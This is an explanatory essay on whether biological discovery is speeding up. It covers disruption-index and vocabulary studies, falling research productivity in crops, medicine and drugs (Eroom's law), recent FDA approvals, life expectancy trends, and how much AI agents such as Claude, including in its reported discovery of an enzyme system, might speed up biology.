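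Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who include Park, Leahey and Funk, reply to Petersen's group in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of 105 studies. They object that a sample starting in 1995 misses the steepest part of the decline, and that leaving out papers with fewer than ten references may exclude disruptive work. This is a fair defence of a decline since 1945, but 1995 to 2015 is the more relevant period for judging whether biology has sped up recently.

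A large majority of the 105 studies report a decline, including studies of radiology, breast cancer research and pharmacy. Many apply versions of the same index to overlapping databases, so they share its weaknesses. The more useful studies don't rely on citations. Bowen and colleagues, for example, analysed the text of US patents and found that disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Disruptiveness rose in some fields, however, such as fetal surgery.

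On 12 August 2026, Nature published the critique and a reply side by side. The critique's title was more cautious than in 2024, changing from calling data errors "the hidden drivers" of the decline to saying that they "can partially drive" it. In a statement from VUB, the critics' university in Brussels, Vincent Ginis nevertheless says that almost the entire decline disappears after correction, but that this doesn't show science is becoming more groundbreaking. INSEAD, Park's business school, announced that the reply had refuted the criticism. The Economist heard both sides and judged the question still open.

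After correction, the decline is smaller, and most of it probably happened several decades ago. The corrected model shows a fall of 0.082 across all fields together, well under half the original fall in the life sciences, the field where the index originally fell least. The correction for missing references does not address the growing length of reference lists, and researchers disagree about how well the model accounts for it. The index gives no reliable evidence of a trend in either direction since the mid-1990s.

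The finding that the number of highly disruptive papers has stayed constant is also less certain than it seems, because the count included papers with missing references. If missing references caused more papers to be wrongly counted as highly disruptive each year in the 1950s than in the 2000s, the true number has risen.

The result also depends on the score a paper needs to count as disruptive. Wu and colleagues describe a study of 41 million papers in which the share scoring above zero fell from nearly half in 1965 to under a fifth in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed stable. If scientific output grew by 5 per cent a year, there would have been about 15 times as many papers in 2020 as in 1965, and the number scoring above zero would have grown about sixfold.

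### Too many papers to read

The growth of the literature could also change how science works. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed citations among 90 million papers. They found that when a field publishes more papers per year, citations go disproportionately to papers that are already highly cited, and the list of its most-cited papers stops changing. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000.

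They attribute this to readers' limited attention. A biologist who reads 200 papers a year can cover a fifth of a field that publishes 1,000, but only a fiftieth of one that publishes 10,000. Readers in the larger field can't examine most new ideas carefully, so they rely on papers that they and their reviewers already know. A new idea usually gains influence gradually, as one group after another takes it up. In the larger field, the few people who notice it may not work with anyone else who has, so it may never gain a following.

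Growth in the number of papers, even trivial ones, would make good discoveries go unnoticed without any acceleration in discovery. If biologists made ten great discoveries every year, each would be harder to find among 100,000 papers than among 10,000. Colleagues who overlook a discovery are also unlikely to recommend it to a journalist.

Biologists have described something similar. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with more than fifty years in the field is uneasy about how its research culture has changed and blames information overload. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that biologists neglect even highly promising human genes they could study with existing technology. Its figures show that research topics became more fixed around 2000.

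*Below the Surface* (2026), a paper on the resilience of science, cites Chu and Evans as evidence that disruptiveness has declined. But their explanation is at least as much about recognition as about discovery. A paper that should have replaced an older one will have a low disruption score if readers overlook it.

The list of famous papers can also stay the same for a harmless reason. The most-cited paper of all, published in 1951, describes a method for measuring protein. Biologists can keep citing a standard method while their ideas about living things change completely.

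### New words and phrases

The words in papers provide a check that doesn't depend on reference lists. In their 2023 study, Park, Leahey and Funk divided the number of distinct words in a set of papers by the total number of words. If scientists keep finding new things to describe, they should need a wider vocabulary. For abstracts in the life sciences and medicine, the ratio fell by 23 per cent between 1992 and 2010, the smallest fall of any field. For titles, it fell by at least 76 per cent in every field between 1945 and 2010.

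However, this ratio falls as a collection of text gets bigger, because common words keep recurring. In many collections, the number of distinct words grows roughly as the total number of words raised to the power 0.6. At that rate, a 32-fold increase in text would reduce the ratio by 75 per cent even if each new paper were as original as the old ones.

Staša Milojević, an information scientist, avoided this problem in *Quantifying the cognitive extent of science* (2015) by comparing samples with the same number of papers. She counted the distinct phrases in each sample's titles, using about 20 million papers in all from physics, astronomy and biomedicine. A sample that covers a wider range of topics has more distinct phrases. The range of topics and the number of papers did not necessarily grow in the same periods. Papers by large teams also covered a narrower range of topics than the same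 number of papers by small teams.

Santo Fortunato and colleagues summarised this work in a 2018 review, writing that the number of publications grows exponentially while the range of ideas grows only linearly. That would mean discovery in biology is not accelerating. But a count of phrases measures how varied the topics are, not how quickly they are replaced. If biologists dropped a hundred topics each year and took up a hundred new ones, the count would stay the same.

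The economists Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya measured the uptake of new ideas more directly. They dated biomedical terms by when they first appeared in the literature, then checked how recent each paper's terms were. A 1990 paper that uses the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, would count as building on a recent idea because the term dates from the 1980s. In *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020), they found that the US National Institutes of Health had become less likely over time to fund work that built on the most recent advances. That suggests the agency or its applicants became more cautious, but it doesn't measure how many new ideas biologists had.

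If a count of new terms includes only those that later became popular, it is affected by delayed recognition, just as lists of landmarks are. Counting every new term avoids this problem but includes many trivial terms.

A new word may name a discovery, but it may also name a drug, a dataset or a new virus, or be a fashionable label for an old subject. Words such as "novel" don't help identify discoveries either, because researchers now use them so freely in abstracts.

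Some of the greatest discoveries can be described without new words. Watson and Crick titled their paper "Molecular structure of nucleic acids: A Structure for Deoxyribose Nucleic Acid". A few months earlier, Pauling and Corey had titled their mistaken paper "A proposed structure for the nucleic acids". A count of title phrases would hardly distinguish the two papers, but the disruption index separates them clearly.

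### The same decades in citations and words

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Average disruption score in the life sciences, uncorrected | 1945–2010 | From 0.21 to almost zero, falling fastest before about 1980 |
| Disruption score in all fields, with papers lacking references treated separately | 1945–2010 | Down 0.082 |
| Disruption score in all fields, allowing for references, authors and citations | 1995–2015 | No clear trend |
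| Distinct words as a share of all words in life-science abstracts | 1992–2010 | Down 23 per cent |

Both citations and wording suggest that the average paper became less novel in the decades after 1945, although the growth of the literature exaggerates both trends. But experts saw no such decline in biology's best work, and rated the prizewinning medical discoveries of the 1950s to the 1980s above earlier ones. Both results could be true if the number of outstanding papers did not fall while the number of routine ones multiplied.

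After 1990, disruption scores show no clear trend once researchers allow for longer reference lists, while the vocabulary ratio falls. But the ratio describes the average text, and the discovery rate is a total. If the amount of text in life-science abstracts grew by 5 per cent a year between 1992 and 2010, it multiplied by 2.4, and the number of distinct words rose by about 85 per cent, or 3.5 per cent a year, even as the ratio fell. Part of that rise would come from the larger amount of text alone, because more text contains more rare words, names and misspellings.

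## Comparing biomedical results with research effort

Biologists may produce more results than they used to simply because there are more biologists. Research productivity accounts for this by measuring progress per unit of research effort. If spending on a field grows by 4 per cent a year after inflation while its researchers keep producing 100 results a year, the field's research productivity falls.

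| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort (year 0 = 100) | 100 | 148 | 219 | 324 |
| Results a year | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Research productivity (year 0 = 100) | 100 | 68 | 46 | 31 |

After 30 years, research productivity has fallen by 69 per cent. Someone who counted only results would see a perfectly steady field.

A forecaster who expects the steady results to continue is also assuming that effort will keep growing. Suppose productivity falls because each result makes the next one slightly harder to get. If funders freeze effort in year 30, the yearly number of results drops to about 46 by year 60. But as long as effort keeps growing, falling productivity need not slow discovery. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the economics of ideas, makes this point. Matt Clancy of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also makes it in his OECD review, *Are ideas getting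 harder to find?*, where he writes that society also seems to be trying harder to find ideas.

### Crop yields, cancer and heart disease

Clancy's title comes from the study that started the debate, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They compared progress with research effort in several industries and found falling research productivity in all of them. Their 2017 working paper covers three kinds of result from the life sciences: crop yields, years of life saved and new drugs.

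Economists usually measure research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. In Clancy's example, a scientist earned $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, so $20 million in 1950 and $80 million in 2000 represent the same effort, because each would pay for 1,000 scientists.

For crops, the result is the percentage growth in American yields per acre. The table compares 1969 with 2009, first counting only research on better seeds, and then also research on crop protection, such as pesticides.

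| Crop | Effort, seeds only | Productivity, seeds only | Effort with crop protection | Productivity with crop protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | Up 23.0 times | Down 52.2 times | Up 5.3 times | Down 12.0 times |
| Soybeans | Up 23.4 times | Down 18.7 times | Up 7.3 times | Down 5.8 times |
| Wheat | Up 6.1 times | Down 11.7 times | Up 2.0 times | Down 3.8 times |
| Cotton | Up 10.6 times | Down 3.8 times | Up 1.7 times | Up 1.7 times |

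Yields of the four crops rose steadily between 1960 and 2015, roughly doubling. How much research productivity fell depends heavily on which research counts as effort. Under the broader definition, productivity for cotton rose.

Research effort is harder to measure in medicine because few records divide spending by disease. Bloom and colleagues instead used the number of PubMed papers on each disease, or only the papers that reported clinical trials. They measured results as years of life saved, which they calculated by multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes, the average years of life lost per death, and the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. If cancer causes a quarter of deaths, each cancer death takes away an average of 12 years of life, and the death rate from cancer falls by 2 per cent, the gain is 0.06 years per person, or 60 years per 1,000 people.

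| Disease | Period | Papers | Productivity per paper | Trials | Productivity per trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 1975–2006 | Up 3.5 times | Down 1.2 times | Up 14.1 times | Down 4.8 times |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | Up 5.9 times | Down 8.2 times | Up 16.3 times | Down 22.6 times |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | Up 5.1 times | Down 5.3 times | Up 24.2 times | Down 25.3 times |

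In 1985, each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one. But this measure of research productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas get easier to find before they get harder.

For cancer as a whole, the evidence of falling research productivity is weaker than the trial figures suggest. Measured per paper, productivity fell by only about a sixth in 31 years. Trials increased fourteenfold, four times as much as papers, perhaps because doctors had begun to test treatments more rigorously. If so, the increase in trials would reflect a change in the kind of research rather than an equal increase in effort. The measure of results, the share of patients who survive for five years after diagnosis, is also flawed because earlier diagnosis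 raises it even if nobody lives longer. The heart disease figures avoid this problem by using the death rate in the population, but they also count the benefits of people giving up smoking as results of medical research.

### Eroom's law

The longest record concerns new drugs. In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues divided the number of drugs the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved each year by the industry's research spending. The number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars had halved about every nine years since 1950, a hundredfold fall by 2010. They named the trend "Eroom's law", with "Moore" spelled backwards, to contrast it with Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips over the same decades.

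The paper *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency* proposed four main causes. A new drug has to be better than the old ones, which stay on sale. Regulators tighten their rules after each scandal and rarely loosen them. Companies had been adding staff and money without much regard to the return. They had also come to rely on screening huge numbers of chemicals against single molecular targets, which may work less well than the older method of observing a chemical's effects in animals or patients.

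Scannell's later essay, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, gives most weight to competition from old drugs. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to about a tenth of the branded version's, and it works as well as ever. Generics filled about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and now fill more than 90 per cent. Companies therefore have little reason to look for another antidepressant, even if good ideas for one are plentiful. They turn instead to diseases such as advanced Alzheimer's, where research has had less success.

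Scannell argues that laboratory tests for these diseases are also the worst at predicting what will work in people. Suppose one candidate drug in 100 works. If an animal test passes every good candidate and 1 per cent of the bad ones, about half of those that pass will work in patients. If it passes half of the good ones and half of the bad ones, only one in 100 will work, and screening ten times as many chemicals doesn't improve those odds. Good tests fall out of use because the drugs they identify become generics that new drugs can't compete with, while bad tests can stay in use for decades. This would explain how sequencing, screening and computing could become vastly cheaper while each new drug became more expensive.

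The number of approvals is a crude measure because it counts every drug equally. Scannell points out that an approval today is not equivalent to one in the 1960s, and that most new drugs offer small benefits while a very few, such as the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, are enormously valuable. But these flaws are too small to explain a hundredfold fall. Scannell also reports that the industry's financial return on research has fallen since about 2000.

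A blog post about the 2012 paper, *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, extends the curve of drug costs to an "anti-singularity" in 2329, when a single new drug would cost more than the world produces. The post calls this extrapolation ludicrous, but the trend had held for 60 years, longer than many of the trends extrapolated to a singularity. The curve had already bent when the post appeared.

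### Drug approvals since 2010

The FDA approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year until about 2010, and the number has roughly doubled since then. *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (FDA, 2026) lists the yearly counts for the past decade.

| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs approved | 22 | 46 | 59 | 48 | 53 | 50 | 37 | 54 | 50 | 46 |

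The table leaves out vaccines and gene therapies, which another part of the agency reviews. Counting those, the total for 2025 was 58.

Drug approvals have come faster in 2026. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 40 by 11 September, a pace of about 57 a year, and Brooks (2026), in *FDA News Recap*, counts 22 new therapies in the third quarter, the busiest of the year so far. Even 57 approvals would only roughly match the 2018 record of 59. Approvals rose once, during the 2010s, and have since fluctuated around 50 a year.

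The additional drugs also tend to help fewer people. Half of the drugs approved in 2025 were for rare diseases, which the FDA defines as affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans, and Scannell reports that the number of eligible patients per new drug has declined. *A year in pharmacology*, a review of the 2025 approvals, reports that cancer drugs increasingly target small subtypes of tumour. But it also found that the share of new drugs that work in a way no earlier drug did has held steady at about 38 per cent for six years.

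Research spending has grown much more than drug approvals. The US Congressional Budget Office put the industry's spending at $83 billion in 2019, about ten times the yearly level of the 1980s after inflation. The 48 approvals that year were about twice the 1980s level, so productivity had fallen to roughly a fifth of what it was then. Bloom and colleagues found a similar decline between 1970 and 2014. They estimated that productivity fell by a factor of 11 by 2007, then partly recovered to a fifth of its 1970 level by 2014.

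The decline seems to have stopped. The consultancy Deloitte estimates that the average cost of developing a drug at the largest companies, including failures, rose from about $1.2 billion in 2010 to $2.2 billion in 2018 and was still about $2.2 billion in 2024. If Eroom's law had continued from 2018, the cost would have risen by almost 60 per cent by 2024, before inflation. Companies are getting about as many drugs for their money as they did a decade ago, but far fewer than in 1970.

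### Life expectancy

Drugs are valuable because they help people live longer or better, and life expectancy measures part of that benefit. It has risen in roughly a straight line. Bloom and colleagues report that US life expectancy at birth rose by 3.8 years per decade in the first half of the twentieth century and by 1.8 years per decade from 1950. Women in whichever country had the highest female life expectancy at the time gained a steady 2.4 years per decade from 1840 onwards. Bloom and colleagues saw no sign of a slowdown since 1950, but their data end in the early 2010s.

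American life expectancy at birth has barely risen since then, from 78.9 years in 2014 to 79.0 in 2024. The earlier trend would have brought it to 80.7 by 2024. The pandemic and drug overdoses account for much of the shortfall, so we can infer little from it about progress in biology.

Other rich countries provide better evidence. S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues (2024) found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall between 1990 and 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. The data end before the pandemic, so it doesn't explain the slowdown. José Andrade and colleagues (2025) compared people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. Life expectancy rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. For people born between 1939 and 2000, they forecast gains of only two and a half to three and a half months per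 birth year.

Much of that slowdown comes from the youngest ages, because rich countries have already prevented most deaths in childhood. Saving a newborn adds about 80 years to one life, while saving an 80-year-old may add fewer than ten. So even if medicine prevented the same number of deaths every year, life expectancy would rise more slowly than before. The slowdown shows that the largest gains are over, but it doesn't show that medical researchers have become worse at their work.

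### Absolute and percentage progress

Whether research productivity has fallen can depend on whether progress is measured in absolute or percentage terms. In Clancy's example of American corn, agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while yields rose by 1.5 bushels per acre each year. That was an annual gain of 1.5 per cent when yields were 100 bushels per acre, but 1.0 per cent when they reached 150. Research productivity was therefore constant when measured in bushels but fell by a third when measured in percentages.

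Death rates work the other way round. In the table, the death figures are invented, and researchers put in the same effort in each decade.

| Measure | Start | After 10 years | After 20 years | Absolute progress | Percentage progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn yield, in bushels per acre | 100 | 115 | 130 | 15, then 15 | 15%, then 13% |
| Deaths per 1,000 people | 16 | 8 | 4 | 8, then 4 | 50%, then 50% |

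The death rate falls by a steady percentage, but its absolute decline shrinks by half. A pessimist could therefore use percentages for corn and absolute numbers for deaths, and an optimist could do the opposite.

Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, has defended measuring progress in percentages with the example of computer chips. A new material might let engineers fit 5 per cent more transistors on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred before or a million, so one discovery equals one percentage step. Some biological discoveries plausibly work like that, such as a drug that prevents a tenth of deaths from a disease. It is less clear why a new gene for corn should add more bushels to a good variety than to a poor one.

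Bloom and colleagues use percentages for some measures, but for drugs they count approvals, which they call the conservative choice. Percentages would have made the decline in research productivity look worse, because thirty new drugs a year would expand a stock of 1,000 drugs by 3 per cent but a stock of 1,500 by only 2 per cent.

In most of the cases in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", research productivity falls whether progress is measured as percentage growth or as absolute gains, though the size of the fall differs. For corn, the paper counts only research on corn itself, and by its broader measure that effort grew by a factor of 5.3 between 1969 and 2009. If yields had risen by the same number of bushels per acre every year, research productivity measured in bushels would still have fallen by 81 per cent.

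The discovery rate is a number per year, so absolute progress is the right measure of whether biology is accelerating. By that measure, life expectancy hasn't accelerated since 1950, and drug approvals accelerated only in the 2010s. A steady percentage gain would also count as acceleration, but only exponential acceleration.

### Explanations for the fall

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks the pattern needs no special explanation. In *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), written after he attended a conference on Bloom and colleagues' findings, he argued that people should expect constant progress from exponentially growing effort, and that it would be absurd to expect progress to grow in proportion to effort. By his figures, life expectancy at 65 was rising by about two years per decade in 1930. If that gain had grown in proportion to the number of biomedical researchers, it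 would have reached ten years per decade by about 1955, and people would have stopped dying of old age. If insights in psychology also grew in proportion to researchers, and its ten founders produced ten great insights in a generation, today's 100,000 experimental psychologists should produce 100,000.

These examples are convincing evidence that results don't grow in proportion to effort, but they don't show that results should stay constant. Results could grow more slowly than effort. In Arbesman's model of the ease of discovery, for instance, effort that grows by 5 per cent a year produces 2.4 per cent more discoveries each year.

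Alexander thinks productivity falls because researchers make the easy discoveries first. An alchemist found phosphorus in 1669 by experimenting with urine, while the discovery of element 117 took a particle accelerator, a nuclear reactor and teams in two countries. In biology, for example, geneticists now find genes for retinal disease at less than a third of the rate of the 2010s. The economist Benjamin Jones, whose work Bloom and colleagues cite, adds that each discovery gives the next generation more to learn. Inventors now file their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams.

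Almost everyone else at the conference thought better institutions could fix the problem. Clancy lists several possible causes, including companies' retreat from basic science, an ageing scientific workforce, and the growing importance of citations in judging scientists. Alexander replies that a recent fault in universities can't explain a pattern he sees as far back as ancient Greece, and even in marathon records. The comparison with Greece rests on rough guesses about how many scientists there were, and runners face physical limits that may have no counterpart in research.

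Others blame regulation in particular, arguing that biology is moving quickly but expensive trials and cautious officials delay its applications. Their best example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which were in use within a year of the virus's genome becoming public. However, the vaccine companies also had huge government funding and an unusually easy target, and the virus was spreading so widely that trials could quickly show whether the vaccines worked.

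The FDA's review is now a small part of the delay. In 2025 it approved 85 per cent of the new drugs at the first attempt, and 72 per cent had used at least one of its faster routes. A new scheme aims to cut some reviews from 10–12 months to one or two, which would save less than a year in a process that commonly takes more than a decade. If regulation is the main obstacle, the problem must be the trials that companies have to complete before they apply. But research productivity fell further for corn seeds than for drugs, even though plant breeders don't have to run trials on patients.

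Adam Green, a biotechnology essayist, agrees that biology has sped up and medicine has not, but blames the way biologists do research. They try to break living things down into understandable mechanisms, and their tools have become very good at this. Green argues that doctors need control more than understanding. He would train machine-learning models to predict how to return a diseased cell or tissue to health, even if no one can explain the predictions. He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of laboratory systems that behave enough like human bodies to supply the training data.

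Green's evidence that biology has sped up is mainly better tools and larger datasets. Discoveries have not kept pace with either, so the difficulty he describes may be in turning data into knowledge as much as in turning knowledge into medicine. He and Scannell both think medicine lacks good experimental substitutes for patients, but they disagree about the remedy because Scannell expects machine learning to struggle with the same poor data.

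### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Comparing old and new fields would help show whether productivity is falling because easy discoveries are running out or because institutions are bad. In the first case, productivity should be high after a new tool opens a field and then fall, at a different date in each field. In the second, fields of every age should decline together. The burst of retinal gene discoveries and the early rise in cancer productivity both fit the first pattern. Comparisons between countries so far also count against a purely American cause. Clancy describes work by Boeing and Hünermund that found productivity falling in Chinese and German companies too, although scientists in all three countries compete for citations, which could be a shared institutional cause.

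Clinical trial results can help show whether regulation or poor laboratory tests are the greater obstacle to new drugs. If regulation were the main obstacle, most candidates would work in patients and would be awaiting approval for sale. That is clearly not the case for cancer drugs, which Scannell reports have among the highest failure rates in clinical trials. In 2018, about 1,500 of them were in human trials based on laboratory tests that nearly everyone involved considered inadequate. A fuller test would compare the cost of trials per patient in countries with stricter and looser rules.

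Medical gains may also lag behind discovery. If new knowledge takes 20 or 30 years to reach patients, the genome research of the 2000s should produce many new treatments for common diseases by the 2030s. Green and Scannell would expect large gains only where researchers have good substitutes for patients. The rise in approvals since 2010 supports their view so far, because much of it came from treatments for rare diseases caused by a single gene, which are the easiest to reproduce in the laboratory.

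Alexander's view is the hardest to test, because it concerns long trends and budgets usually change slowly. One exception is the US National Institutes of Health, whose budget doubled between 1998 and 2003 and then grew more slowly than inflation. Researchers could compare the fields that gained most from the doubling with those that gained least, using discoveries that experts have had twenty years to assess. If important discoveries were no more common in the fields with the most new money, extra effort would seem to achieve very little. If they were much more common there, but the advantage faded as the easier problems ran out, that would support the explanation Alexander prefers.

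## Estimating how much AI speeds up biology

Until recently, research effort could grow only as fast as funders could find and pay researchers. AI that did researchers' work would remove that limit. Dario Amodei predicted in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that such AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience and runs Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude.

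### The case for a tenfold speed-up

Amodei's five to ten years start only when "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can direct experiments through robots or human assistants. Millions of copies would run at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought such AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer, so the pace of biology before it arrives can't refute his prediction.

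He starts from the claim that a few major discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of biology's progress. Most of his examples are methods, such as CRISPR gene editing and genome sequencing. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make these discoveries at least ten times as often, because the limit seems to be talent. The same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Successful projects also tended to be small and neglected, which suggests that money and equipment weren't the main obstacle. Since most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue many at once.

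Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one, because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. He also rejects what he calls "the Singularity", in which a superior intelligence solves almost every problem within days. He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, and only a large study can detect a small benefit. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months.

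This reasoning relies only on successes. Talented people on small budgets also pursued many ideas that failed, and missed opportunities are much easier to see afterwards. CRISPR itself is a mixed example. Researchers noticed the odd repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, but they could not match the sequences between the repeats to viruses until 2005, when databases held enough viral DNA. Experiments in 2007 showed that the system protects bacteria, and in 2011 biologists found a second RNA molecule that the cutting enzyme needs. A genius reading the literature in 1990 could not have deduced all this, though one reading it in 2005 might have saved several of the seven years that remained.

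The prediction also depends on whether the rest of biology speeds up. Suppose major discoveries supply half of all progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues as before. Total progress is then 5.5 times as fast, so ten years produce 55 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate, which is near the bottom of Amodei's range. His range extends higher because he assumes that most other progress follows from the major discoveries, but it would do so only after a delay.

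### Slow experiments

A few weeks after Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty replied in *Levers for Biological Progress* that many of biology's bottlenecks are physical. Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells, which nearly every project in molecular biology requires, takes up to a week. Human cells divide about once a day, and Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. Experiments are also expensive. A human gene made to order costs several hundred dollars. The price of making one letter of DNA fell from about $20 in 2000 to about $0.10, but it stopped falling around 2020.

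Some delays come from causes that no database records. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's London laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. The cause was a chemical that leaked from a rubber gasket and interfered with a reaction.

Living things are also hard to predict. If a biologist moves a gene from a plant into the bacterium *E. coli*, nobody can reliably predict whether the cell will make a working protein. When researchers deleted a gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40 per cent of the animals died as newborns and the others appeared entirely normal.

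Amodei lists much the same obstacles, but he expects AI to find ways around them, for example by inventing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. McCarty thinks biologists may first have to produce better data, because the measurements needed to train an AI to simulate a cell don't exist yet. Events up to 2026 fit McCarty's view better. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) still described the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can carry out as a significant constraint.

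### The arithmetic of a partly faster project

AI already greatly speeds up some parts of biological research. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had made aspects of drug design around ten times faster, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. The effect on a whole project depends on how much of its time those aspects take up.

Suppose a project takes 12 years, with four years of design and analysis and eight years of experiments and trials. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, they take 0.4 years. The whole project then takes 8.4 years, a speed-up of only 1.4. In general, if a fraction f of the time becomes s times faster, the overall speed-up is

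S = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law. The table applies the same reasoning to the 12-year project.

| Design and analysis faster by | Experiments and trials faster by | Total time in years | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 12 | 1 |
| 10 times | No change | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Any amount, however large | No change | More than 8 | Less than 1.5 |
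| 10 times | 2 times | 4.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.2 | 10 |

Once design is ten times faster, speeding it up further saves little time, but doubling the speed of experiments and trials nearly halves the remaining time. Making the whole project ten times faster would require cutting the eight years of experiments and trials to 1.2 years or less, even if design took no time.

The fraction f varies between fields. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that scientists at the two institutes use Claude for analysis, annotation and coordination, tasks that can make research take years. If such tasks took 80 per cent of a project's time, making them ten times faster would make the whole project about 3.6 times faster.

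The next table sorts common tasks by what sets their pace. Most of the timings in the first column are McCarty's, and the second column is a rough judgement.

| Task | Likely speed-up from AI |
|---|---|
| Searching the literature and DNA databases | Very large, because computers do all of it |
| Designing a protein or drug molecule | Large for the design, much smaller once someone has to make and test it |
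| Inserting DNA into cells (up to a week) | Modest, unless someone invents a different method |
| Growing human cells (about a day per division) | Small |
| Following a disease that takes decades | Almost none, unless an early sign can stand in for the outcome |
| Trials in patients | Small for a weak drug, larger for one whose benefit is obvious |

### More projects at once

The discovery rate can rise even if no project gets faster. A laboratory that always has 12 projects under way, each lasting 12 years, finishes one a year. If it has 120 under way, it finishes ten a year, and each still takes 12 years.

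AI could make this possible without ten times as many scientists, because scientists spend much of an experiment waiting. Suppose only two of the eight experimental years are hands-on work, and the rest are spent waiting for cells to grow or mice to age. Each project then takes six years of a scientist's time, four for design and analysis and two at the bench, so 12 scientists finish two projects a year. If AI makes design and analysis ten times faster, a project takes 2.4 years of a scientist's time, and the same 12 people can finish five a year.

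In this example, each project gets 1.4 times faster, but the discovery rate rises by a factor of 2.5. The laboratory would have about 42 projects under way instead of 24, so it would need room for more cells and mice. The discovery rate can rise more than the speed of each project because more projects run in parallel, and this is the best reply to people who argue that AI can't accelerate biology because the speed of cells is fixed. Amodei makes the same argument when he combines an unavoidable delay in each experiment with "massive parallelism".

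Parallel work does not save time when each step depends on the result of the last. The development of CRISPR after 1987 was partly sequential in this way. If a treatment requires five experiments in a row, each lasting two years, a thousand laboratories working in parallel will still need ten years, unless one can guess an intermediate result and skip ahead.

AI could also raise the discovery rate by choosing better projects. If it raises the share of projects that succeed from one in ten to one in five, the number of successes doubles, even though each experiment takes as long as before.

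### The enzyme system that Claude found

Anthropic set up a life sciences research group in spring 2026 and announced its first discovery in September. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude made it "with only high-level direction from our scientists". *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the technical details. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

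*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new reverse transcriptase systems. One agent (a copy of the model that works on its own) planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents found about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to review.

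The best find came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, an agent noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The team named the resulting family ART. It combines the enzyme with a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats similar to those in CRISPR.

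Yoon and colleagues explain why this matters for speed. Sequence databases double about every four years. Ordinary software sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses those that are unusual in other ways. Experts could spot them but can't read billions of sequences. If AI agents can do both, they relieve a bottleneck. 张 (2026) adds in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a Chinese newspaper report on the find, that Anthropic hopes to cut such analysis from weeks or months of expert time to hours.

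People did all the laboratory work, which confirmed that the virus's repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. Published data from a *Staphylococcus* virus supported this, since these RNAs made up as much as 8 per cent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does for the virus. People also had a larger role in the analysis than the announcement suggests. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) says that, according to the technical report, the human authors directed the analysis after the initial search, while Claude wrote and ran the code.

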